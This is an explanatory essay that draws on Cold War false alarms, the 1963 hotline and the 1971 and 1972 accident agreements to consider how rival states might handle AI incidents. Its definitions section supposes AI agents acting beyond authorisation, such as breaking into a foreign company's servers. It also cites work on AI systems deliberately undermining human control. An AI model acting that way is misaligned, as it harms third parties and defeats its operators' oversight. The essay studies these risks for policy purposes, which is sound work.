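# Cold War false alarms and accident agreements as models for handling AI incidents between rival states

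## Why an accident between rivals can be mistaken for an attack

During the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), the United States and the Soviet Union came to keep nuclear missiles ready to fire within minutes, and both watched for signs of an attack. Faulty sensors, misread exercises and weapons accidents sometimes produced such signs when no attack was coming. The two governments responded by setting up a hotline, a standing direct link for use in a crisis, and by agreeing on rules for notifying each other of accidents and tests.

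Artificial intelligence has revived interest in these arrangements. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already proposed one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, drawing partly on the record of nuclear weapons and partly on cybersecurity and public health.

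### AI incidents and rogue-system incidents

An AI incident is a discrete event in which the malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. Compromise means that an outsider has broken into the system or taken it over. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. Elmgren and Koh also exclude them, because such problems need sustained repair rather than an urgent message.

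Official definitions of an AI incident are different. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it has already led to harm, which can be anything from an injury or a power cut to a breach of intellectual property rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Between rival states, a copyright dispute hardly matters, but a near miss (an event that could have led to disaster and did not) may matter a great deal, so it makes sense to include serious hazards and leave out minor harms.

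A rogue-system incident occurs when an AI system takes harmful actions that its developer or operator did not intend or authorise. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, might break into a foreign company's servers while working on an unrelated assignment. The same break-in would be an attack if an intelligence service had ordered it.

"Loss of control" is a related but much less settled term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed its definitions and found no consensus. Only some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, and only some imply that control is lost permanently. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage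 and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and has the worst possible outcome, such as human extinction. Rogue-system incidents can fall under either of the lower two degrees. Stix and colleagues also warn that vague definitions encourage "crying wolf", and a government that receives dramatic messages about small faults will probably read the next one less carefully.

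*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts these events by cause, separating adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, from accidental ones, which arise from systemic factors such as long overdependence on AI. This distinction matters to whoever has to contain the system, but a foreign government affected by the incident more urgently needs to know whether a person ordered it. The definition of a rogue-system incident therefore depends on human intent, regardless of what happened inside the system.

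### False warnings, accidents and routine acts

An event can pass for an attack in three quite different situations, and they differ mainly in who knows the truth.

In a false warning, one side's sensors or computers indicate an attack by the other side when there is none. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, from the Brookings Institution, describes how a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles in September 1983. The suspected country knows it has fired nothing, but it may not know it is suspected. Even if it denies firing, the other side cannot rely on the denial, because an attacker would also deny it.

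When an accident harms a rival state, the damage is real but the intent is unclear. The country responsible may know within minutes that nobody ordered an attack, or it may need weeks to find out. With AI, its government may at first know nothing about the accident, because the system can belong to a private company that has not noticed or reported the problem.

A state can mistake a rival's routine act, which is deliberate and harmless, for preparation for an attack. According to the Brookings account, forces in NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 put dummy warheads on aircraft, and Soviet intelligence could not tell they were dummies. People seldom think to explain what they consider routine. A large test of an AI system's hacking ability could also look like preparation for an attack from abroad, as could a sudden order to disconnect military networks.

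### Detection, interpretation, disclosure and response

Four steps lie between the event and its consequences. Detection is when somebody notices that something is wrong. Interpretation is the attempt to establish what happened and whether it was intentional, and it includes attribution, which means finding out who or what caused the event. Disclosure is what one side tells the other, if anything. Response is what governments then do, from waiting and asking questions to putting forces on alert or striking. The steps overlap. A government may act before it has finished interpreting the event, and what one side discloses becomes evidence for the other side's interpretation.

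Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, show how much a state's response to an incident can depend on who or what it believes caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, with 50 participants in all, including current and former senior officials. They played the president's top national security advisers after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. Players who thought China was responsible saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was the cause, they thought the United States would need rapid Chinese help to lock down networks. They judged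 these responses mutually exclusive, since a country cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

The players also looked for measures that would be right whoever was to blame, such as hardening military command systems and isolating suspect data centres. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options. The exercises were short role-plays by Americans about an imagined event, so they are weak evidence of what a real government would do, but better evidence that the choice of response depends on who is thought to be responsible. No one played China, so the exercises did not test how a rival would react to these measures. A rival that sees a country harden its command systems during a crisis may conclude that the country is preparing to fight.

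### Launch on warning

Leaders have very little time to interpret a warning of nuclear attack. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. It appeals to states with missiles in fixed silos because an enemy can find and destroy those missiles if their owner waits. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that publishes declassified documents, dates the practice in American strategy to the late 1970s. Military papers often use "launch under attack" for the same thing, although some commanders kept that phrase for a launch that waits for confirmation. Soviet thinking is poorly documented, but planners seem to have considered their early warning systems too weak for a quick launch at first, and to have taken the option more seriously by the early 1980s.

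A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine close to the coast can arrive in about 10. For the longer flight, NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, subtracts the time needed to launch a reply, which is two minutes for missiles in silos and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes to detect and check the attack, reach the president, explain the options and decide.

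*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the United States would spend those minutes. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Crews at the command centres receive the data and report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars can detect the missiles roughly 10 minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. The procedure compares infrared and radar data because they rely on different physical principles, so that a fault in one will not appear in the other. But the president may decide before the radars can detect the missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre can send out a launch order within a minute of receiving it. When the flight time is only 10 minutes, the radar check may come too late to help.

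American officials argued for decades about whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack, and the National Security Archive has collected many of their papers. A planning study from the Eisenhower years pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back, and called it essential not to fire them on a false warning. In 1970 Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, saw an advantage in launch on warning because an enemy who expected the silos to be empty would have less reason to attack them. William Odom, a White House official, objected to such thinking in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would also be hitting empty silos. The veteran official Paul Nitze thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis.

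Critics still argue that a president who could not launch so fast would have to wait for better information. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counters that a massive launch within 30 minutes was never a president's only option, even during the Cold War. Both points can be true. Physics sets the flight time, but the pressure to respond within it comes partly from how a country has chosen to base its missiles and write its plans.

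### What an alarm is worth in a crisis

Nitze's remark about crises has some arithmetic behind it. Take a warning sensor with illustrative figures, which describe no real system. It catches 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. That sounds reliable. Whether to believe it, though, depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, a quantity that statisticians call the base rate. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, then the chance that an alarm is genuine is

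0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

The top line counts true alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms. The result is easier to see over 100,000 days of each kind:

| | Quiet period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack on a given day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Days with an attack | 1 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | about 1 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 99 |
| Chance that an alarm means an attack | about 1% | about 91% |

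The sensor is the same in both columns and makes practically the same number of mistakes. An officer who dismisses the alarm in the quiet period will be right 99 times in 100, but in the crisis the same officer, looking at the same screen, has good reason to believe it. Knight-Boyle notes that crews would be especially likely to pass a warning up to the president if the country were already in a crisis. That is sensible on these numbers, but it also means that a false alarm is most likely to reach the president when it can do the most harm.

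Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and fails independently of it. If it detects nothing during the crisis, the chance of an attack drops from 91% to about 9%. A president who launches before radar can confirm or contradict the first warning gives up this check. The benefit disappears if both sensors feed the same faulty computer.

The figure of 1 in 100 in the crisis column is, in practice, a judgement by frightened people about their enemy's intentions. If they have misjudged and the real chance is still 1 in 100,000, the alarm is still 99% likely to be false, however convincing it looks to them. The same reasoning applies to an accident where the damage is real and only the intent is in doubt. After foreign software causes a power failure, officials will weigh malice against malfunction, and lean towards malice if they already expect a war. They have even less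 evidence to judge by when an AI system is involved, because there is no long record of how often such systems fail in ways that resemble an attack.

### The disclosure dilemma

A government can try to prevent a misreading by explaining what happened. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives the example of a US autonomous system that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military might well want to tell China's People's Liberation Army what was happening, because Chinese commanders could otherwise assume that Washington had ordered the system's movements.

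A state that tells a rival about an accident confirms that the system involved exists and gives some idea of what it can do. It also reveals a weakness that the rival may learn to exploit, and it admits fault, which invites demands for compensation and trouble at home. A state that gets a false warning from its own sensors has a similar problem, because asking a rival whether it has just fired a missile means admitting that those sensors may be broken.

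Legislators have faced the same reluctance within a single country. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, to a state office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public records requests and directs state officials to consider trade secrets and national security before sharing them, even with the federal government. It does not list foreign governments as recipients. A 15-day deadline may suit a regulator, but it is far too slow for a military crisis, and a government cannot warn a rival about an accident that its companies have not yet reported.

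A government that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident, so a statement alone would do little to convince the rival. Logs, a technical account of the fault, or help in shutting the system down would be more convincing, but they also reveal the most. An early message will probably contain errors, and later corrections can look like a cover story. But if the government waits until it is sure, the rival may trace the damage first and take the silence as a sign of guilt.

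Elmgren and Koh propose that the two governments voluntarily exchange only factual, technical information about incidents and keep arguments about attribution out of the channel. They also want the two sides to agree on what counts as an incident, which Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, put first among the tasks of a standing dialogue. These narrow rules make it easier to report a minor fault. They help less when an accident exposes a secret weapon or a serious vulnerability, because a government then has the strongest reasons to stay silent and the voluntary rules allow it to.

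## 1962 to 1972: the hotline and the first accident agreements

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war. They had no direct line, so they bargained largely through their embassies. Messages to the embassies travelled over commercial telegraph lines, according to a 1963 news report reprinted by the blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007). Staff then had to decode, translate and deliver them, so a message often took hours to arrive.

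The delay was especially awkward when messages conflicted. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how President John Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and had to guess what he wanted. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A day later, he also wanted the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Asking him which letter counted would have taken hours more. When Khrushchev finally agreed to withdraw the missiles, Moscow broadcast his answer on public radio, which was faster than sending it through an embassy.

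Diplomats had discussed a direct link as early as 1958. According to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, both countries included one in their 1962 disarmament plans, but Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its programme. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington proposed a separate agreement on the link and was surprised when the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. Miller notes that the Americans warned in their working paper that a government could mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one, and might react too fast and too strongly in a crisis. They wanted to reserve the link for emergencies but saw no need to list these in advance. Elmgren and Koh would have the United States and China first agree on what counts as an AI incident, whereas the negotiators of 1963 let the sender decide what counted as an emergency.

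### How the hotline worked

The hotline, which opened on 30 August 1963, was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Operators typed a message in one capital and a machine in the other printed it. The historian Bernd Greiner told the German broadcaster DW, in *Ukraine war*, that both powers wanted a link that nobody else could listen in on, and that text was safer than a telephone. An eavesdropper can tap a telegraph cable too, so the secrecy came from encryption.

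The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), whose technical annex is longer than the agreement itself. Messages went by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Operators used a radio circuit through Tangier to coordinate with each other, and it carried the messages if the cable failed. Both circuits were always open and could carry traffic in both directions at once. The Soviet Union paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki.

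Each side wrote in its own language, so Washington received Russian and Moscow received English. For this, the two governments gave each other four sets of printing equipment with a year's spare parts. They also needed a cipher that neither side had to trust the other to design. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, identifies the cipher machines as a Norwegian model. Norway belonged to NATO, but using a foreign commercial machine meant that neither power had to reveal its own technology. The machine worked only with matching key tapes at both ends. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and gave the other side's copies to that side's embassy in its own capital.

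In *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*, Vergun (2013) interviewed Glenn Nordin, an army translator who served at the American terminal in the Pentagon from 1963 to 1966. Nordin said that each team had an officer and an enlisted soldier, who both translated, and a teleprinter operator. The two sides tested the line every hour. Nordin sent passages from an American geography schoolbook to exercise the equipment without sounding like propaganda. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable while ploughing, which caused "some concern", Nordin recalled, but the operators soon restored contact. If the line had been silent between crises, each side might have wondered what a sudden break meant. Hourly tests and a second route made it easier to recognise that a cable had simply broken.

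Time stamps in the source notes to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that several hotline messages took three to seven minutes to go from one terminal to the other. American staff could give President Lyndon Johnson a first, spoken translation a few minutes later. People caused longer delays than the equipment did. After Johnson approved a message on the evening of 6 June, 38 minutes passed before operators sent it, and it then reached Moscow in five. Johnson had waited eight hours that day for an answer from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin.

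### The June 1967 war and the USS *Liberty*

On 5 June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt, and the war soon drew in Jordan and Syria. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides. That morning Soviet Premier Kosygin sent what the State Department's *Editorial Note* calls the first substantive message on the hotline, which had opened nearly four years earlier. He and President Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days. The link had previously carried little besides tests and New Year's greetings, and officials had to learn how it worked during the crisis. According to *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the USS Liberty, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara found out only then that the terminal was in the Pentagon, and had the line extended.

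There were also small misunderstandings. American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin, so the president's first message began "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, told the story to Davis, who recorded it in *Memorandum of Conversation*. The misunderstanding did no harm, but it shows how closely each side read the other's wording.

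On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. For over an hour Washington did not know who was responsible. The times below are in Washington time and come from declassified documents, including Gettys (1967), in *Memorandum for the Record*, and the *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)* (1967).

| Time | Event |
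|---|---|
| About 8:00 | Israeli forces begin the attack |
| 9:11 | The Pentagon's command centre hears of it by telephone |
| 9:39 | The American fleet commander authorises pilots to use force to protect the ship |
| About 9:45 | Planned launch of armed aircraft from two carriers |
| 10:15 | The State Department telephones the Soviet embassy about the flights |
| 10:40 | The fleet recalls the aircraft |
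| 10:45 | The Pentagon receives Israel's admission and apology |
| 11:17 | Johnson's hotline message leaves Washington, reaching Moscow at 11:24 |
| 12:20 | Kosygin replies |

Johnson wrote that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship by mistake, and that the carrier *Saratoga* had orders to send aircraft to investigate. He said this was the aircraft's "sole purpose" and asked Kosygin to make sure the "proper parties" knew. Kosygin replied that he had immediately passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt.

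The explanation was useful because it came before the Soviets had to work out for themselves what the flights meant. Soviet forces were watching the American fleet closely, and American warplanes heading towards Egypt in the middle of an Arab–Israeli war could easily have looked like the United States joining in on Israel's side. Moscow had not asked about the aircraft or accused anyone. An explanation that follows an accusation sounds like an excuse, and by then the accuser may have promised an ally a response that it would have to take back. The message also included details that Soviet observers could compare with what they saw, and it gave Kosygin a chance to warn the Egyptians before they reacted.

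However, judging by the timetable, an ordinary telephone call deserves much of the credit. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, had already told the Soviet chargé d'affaires at 10:15 that eight aircraft were on their way. That was about half an hour after their planned launch and an hour before they were due at the ship. Johnson's message explaining the flight left only after the fleet had recalled the aircraft. Investigation was also not their only purpose, since Martin, the fleet commander, had authorised the pilots to destroy attacking forces if necessary. If they had met Egyptian forces and opened fire, the president's written assurance to Moscow would have been untrue.

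American officials were nevertheless pleased with the exchange. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote that day that preventing such misreadings was one reason the link existed, and Thompson later told Davis that the message had made a big impression on the Russians. Officials tend to remember such successes as more orderly than they were. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions* (1967) records Secretary of State Dean Rusk telling senators the next day that Washington had first used the hotline when it suspected Egypt, and then again to correct that suspicion. Only one hotline message in the documents announces the attack, and it already names Israel, while the earlier warning was Kohler's call.

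The disclosure was also easy for Johnson to make because the *Liberty* was the victim and he had no fault to admit. He called it an "auxiliary ship" and so avoided saying that it gathered intelligence. Israel, which did have an accident to admit, told Washington within three hours. Rusk was furious about the attack, but he told the Israeli ambassador that this speed might have prevented very serious consequences.

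### Threats over the hotline

Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. Israel was advancing in Syria, and he warned that unless it stopped within hours the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained those words, which would have been hard to do with a telephone call. Johnson kept his reply calm and showed firmness through the Sixth Fleet instead. He ordered it to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean, as Saunders records in *Memorandum for the Record*, and CIA director Richard Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately.

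Miller concludes that at this moment the hotline intensified the crisis, which eased partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted and was ready to stop. Kosygin could have sent his threat by other means, so the hotline can hardly be blamed for more than speeding its delivery. Miller argues more broadly that a hotline is only a channel for messages. Neither side used it in the tense weeks before the war. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that he had helped draft a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he had used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

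The 1963 memorandum required the two governments to keep the line working and deliver its messages promptly, but it did not require them to send any. A government that preferred to hide an accident could choose not to use the line.

### The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union committed to reporting nuclear incidents to each other in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the first negotiations to limit the two countries' nuclear missiles. Early in the talks, both sides showed that they worried about accidental war, and the delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce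 the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) includes this history and the agreement's text. The two governments signed a second agreement on the same day as the first, adding satellite circuits to the hotline.

Article 1 commits each side to maintain its own safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". It gives neither side the right to inspect the other's safeguards.

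Article 2 requires the two governments to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage. This second duty gives the rival evidence beyond the notification itself, because an attacker would be unlikely to report a missile as astray and visibly try to destroy it. The condition about the risk of war narrows the article's scope considerably, since a bomb that falls from an aircraft over its owner's territory may alarm nobody abroad.

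Article 3 covers false alarms. Each side must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Again, this applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty is hard for a frightened government to carry out, because it must report an unexplained object to the country it suspects of launching it. Reporting interference is just as delicate, because jamming a warning system would be a sensible first move in a real attack. But if the rival is innocent, the message gives it a chance to say so or to explain the object.

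Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of a planned missile launch, but only if the missile will fly beyond its national territory in the direction of the other country. Tests that stay within national territory, or go out over an ocean away from the rival, are exempt. Giving notice is the easiest duty in the agreement to carry out, because a planned test leaves plenty of time to write a message and nobody has done anything wrong. Under a later protocol, the two sides sent these notices through special risk reduction centres.

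Article 5 commits each side to act in other unexplained nuclear incidents so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation. Each side may inform the other or ask for information, but neither is required to. Under Article 6, urgent messages go mainly by the hotline, and less urgent ones can go through diplomatic channels. The remaining articles provide for consultations and amendments, and keep the agreement in force indefinitely from the day of signature.

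The agreement requires notice "immediately" but sets no specific deadline, doesn't specify what a message must contain, and has no penalty for failing to send one. The main thresholds for reporting also require a state to judge how its rival will interpret an event, since that interpretation largely determines whether the event creates a risk of war. Someone who knows that an explosion was an accident may underestimate how threatening it looks from abroad and decide there is nothing to report.

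### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

Incidents at sea were more frequent and less dramatic. During the 1960s American and Soviet ships shadowed and sometimes bumped each other, aircraft flew past at close range, and both sides made threatening movements. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to their practical approach and the lack of political attention. John Warner, the American secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

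Its rules concern what captains and pilots do and are far more concrete than those of 1971. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets out the main duties. Ships must remain "well clear" of each other to avoid collisions. They may not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations, and formations must keep out of busy areas with recognised traffic schemes. A ship may spy on another, but only from a safe distance.

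The agreement also bans simulated attacks. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship of the other navy, throw objects towards it or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not practise attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, or perform aerobatics over its ships. These acts are harmless in themselves, but the other crew has only seconds to decide whether a real attack has begun.

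Ships close to each other also use international signal codes to show what they are about to do, such as when a carrier is preparing to launch aircraft, and they signal when submarines are exercising below. Each side broadcasts a warning to mariners, as a rule three to five days before activities that endanger ships or aircraft, such as missile firings.

After a collision or a close call, the two navies exchange information through the naval attachés in their embassies. Their officers also meet every year to review the past year's incidents. An admiral can therefore complain to another admiral about a reckless captain without starting a dispute between governments. Because the meetings are routine, neither side has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to call one. The hotline had no such routine, which is partly why the first people to use it seriously had no experience with it.

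### Whether incidents at sea fell

American naval officials reported fewer dangerous encounters after 1972. Their reports are some evidence that the rules worked, since they had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviet navy, but navies decide what to record as an incident, and an agreement can change what they record. Other governments evidently thought the rules worth having. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind with Moscow. This demand is weaker evidence that the rules worked than a fall in collisions would be.

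Sceptics can also point out that relations were already improving. Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement during President Nixon's visit to Moscow, at the height of détente, the relaxation of tension in the early 1970s. Captains may have had fewer orders to harass each other because their governments were getting on better. Comparing the years just before and after 1972 cannot separate this from the effect of the rules.

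The years after détente collapsed are a better test of the agreement. It stayed in force and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, so contact between the navies did not depend entirely on goodwill between leaders. But harassment also continued. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own and where it did not accept that high-seas rules applied. The agreement could do little about a collision that a government had ordered. It probably did reduce accidents and misreadings between crews who wanted to avoid them, though nobody can say by how much.

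### What the arrangements assumed

All these arrangements assumed that the dangerous equipment belonged to a state. The 1971 agreement covered nuclear weapons under the two governments' control, and the 1972 rules mainly concerned warships and military aircraft. A government could order its forces to comply and could discipline officers who did not. It would have far less control over an AI system that a private company had built and was running on rented computers.

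They also assumed a known custodian, somebody who physically had the weapon or commanded the ship. Without one, nobody can carry out the duty in Article 2 to make a weapon harmless. Owning software does not guarantee this kind of control. A government may own a program, and a court may hold it responsible for the damage, while copies run on machines that its officials cannot find.

The United States and the Soviet Union could fairly easily agree on what counted as an accident when the event was a stray missile or a collision. Both navies used the same rules of seamanship, and could usually agree on what had happened even if they disagreed about whose fault it was. The attack on the *Liberty* shows how quickly such agreement can break down. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had struck "in error", yet Rusk told the Israeli ambassador the same day that Washington found it amazing that a torpedo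 boat commander could not identify an American ship. Rival states have less common practice to draw on with AI systems, and they may disagree about whether an agent that exceeded its instructions malfunctioned or did roughly what its operator wanted.

Finally, the duty to notify "immediately" assumed that leaders would learn of an accident quickly. They would almost certainly notice a nuclear explosion, but they could miss smaller events. The Pentagon heard about the attack on the *Liberty* more than an hour after it began. That morning, American commanders had ordered the ship to stay at least 100 miles from the coast, but the messages never reached it. Soviet leaders had similar trouble two days earlier, when their diplomat at the United Nations accepted a simple ceasefire while Kosygin was still considering Johnson's offer of one that included an Israeli withdrawal. Kosygin had a direct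 line to the White House, but it seems he could not reach his own delegation in New York quickly enough. Thompson thought that Washington would probably have agreed to the withdrawal.

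## False attack warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 also dealt with warnings of attack, and both countries later had serious false alarms. American computers showed large Soviet attacks in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet satellite system showed a small American one in September 1983. Soviet leaders read about the American alarms in the press within days, but the Soviet alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s.

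### How the American warning system worked

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command, ran its warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed data from warning satellites and ground radars and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

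Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that these three posts also received some data directly from sensors. The satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles reported to NORAD and all three posts. The northern radars that would track missiles from Soviet territory reported only to NORAD. A duty officer at SAC therefore had one display fed by sensors and another fed by NORAD, and the two could differ.

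When the data were ambiguous, the command posts held a telephone conference. Duty officers held the lowest level, the missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and 78 more about possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

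Two of the four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 concerned real objects. In October 1979 a coastal radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile, and in March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise included four launches, one of which looked unusual. False data inside NORAD's computer system caused the other two conferences. William Odom, the White House official who had objected to launch on warning, was military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and received a call about the October alarm at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

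### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The data came from a simulated attack designed to be realistic, so the staff could not dismiss it just by looking at the numbers (Union of Concerned Scientists, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

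NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In a report forwarded to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had not detected any of the submarine-launched missiles shown on the screen. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", but this may be a misprint. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable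 almost from the start. They and Brown had reasons to make the response look orderly, but nothing the forces did that day suggests that anyone in command believed for long that the attack was real.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes a much more frightening version from the memoirs of Robert Gates, then a White House official. In it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski told him to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed the exercise tapes, which points to the November 1979 alarm. But SAC's bombers did not move that day. Their crews did start their engines in the early hours of 3 June 1980, and some writers connect the phone call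 with that night instead. Gates may have combined the two alarms, so his story is poor evidence of how close either one came to reaching the president.

The cause of the 1979 false warning was never entirely clear. According to the National Security Archive, simulated data got into the live display while NORAD was testing software on its main computers, and engineers could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers instead reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials refused for lack of funds. Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the chance of a repeat, and Brzezinski summarized his report as vindicating the system.

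### Brezhnev's protest and the American reply

Pentagon officials tried to reassure the public by saying the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, according to the news report summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The statement increased worry in Moscow.

On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered an oral message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) attached the text to his evening report to Carter. Brezhnev expressed "extreme anxiety" and called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or the secretary of defense, because the world could then be "on the brink of a precipice" without their knowledge. He also demanded that such errors be ruled out "not 99 but all 100 per cent". No government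 could promise that, but it was sensible for a rival to ask who had known after reading the American newspapers.

Odom disagreed. The Soviet news agency TASS had published the same argument two days later. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO ministers were due to decide in December whether to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, and he feared that the Soviet Union would use the alarm to turn the public against the missiles. He wanted to pre-empt this with a sharp reply.

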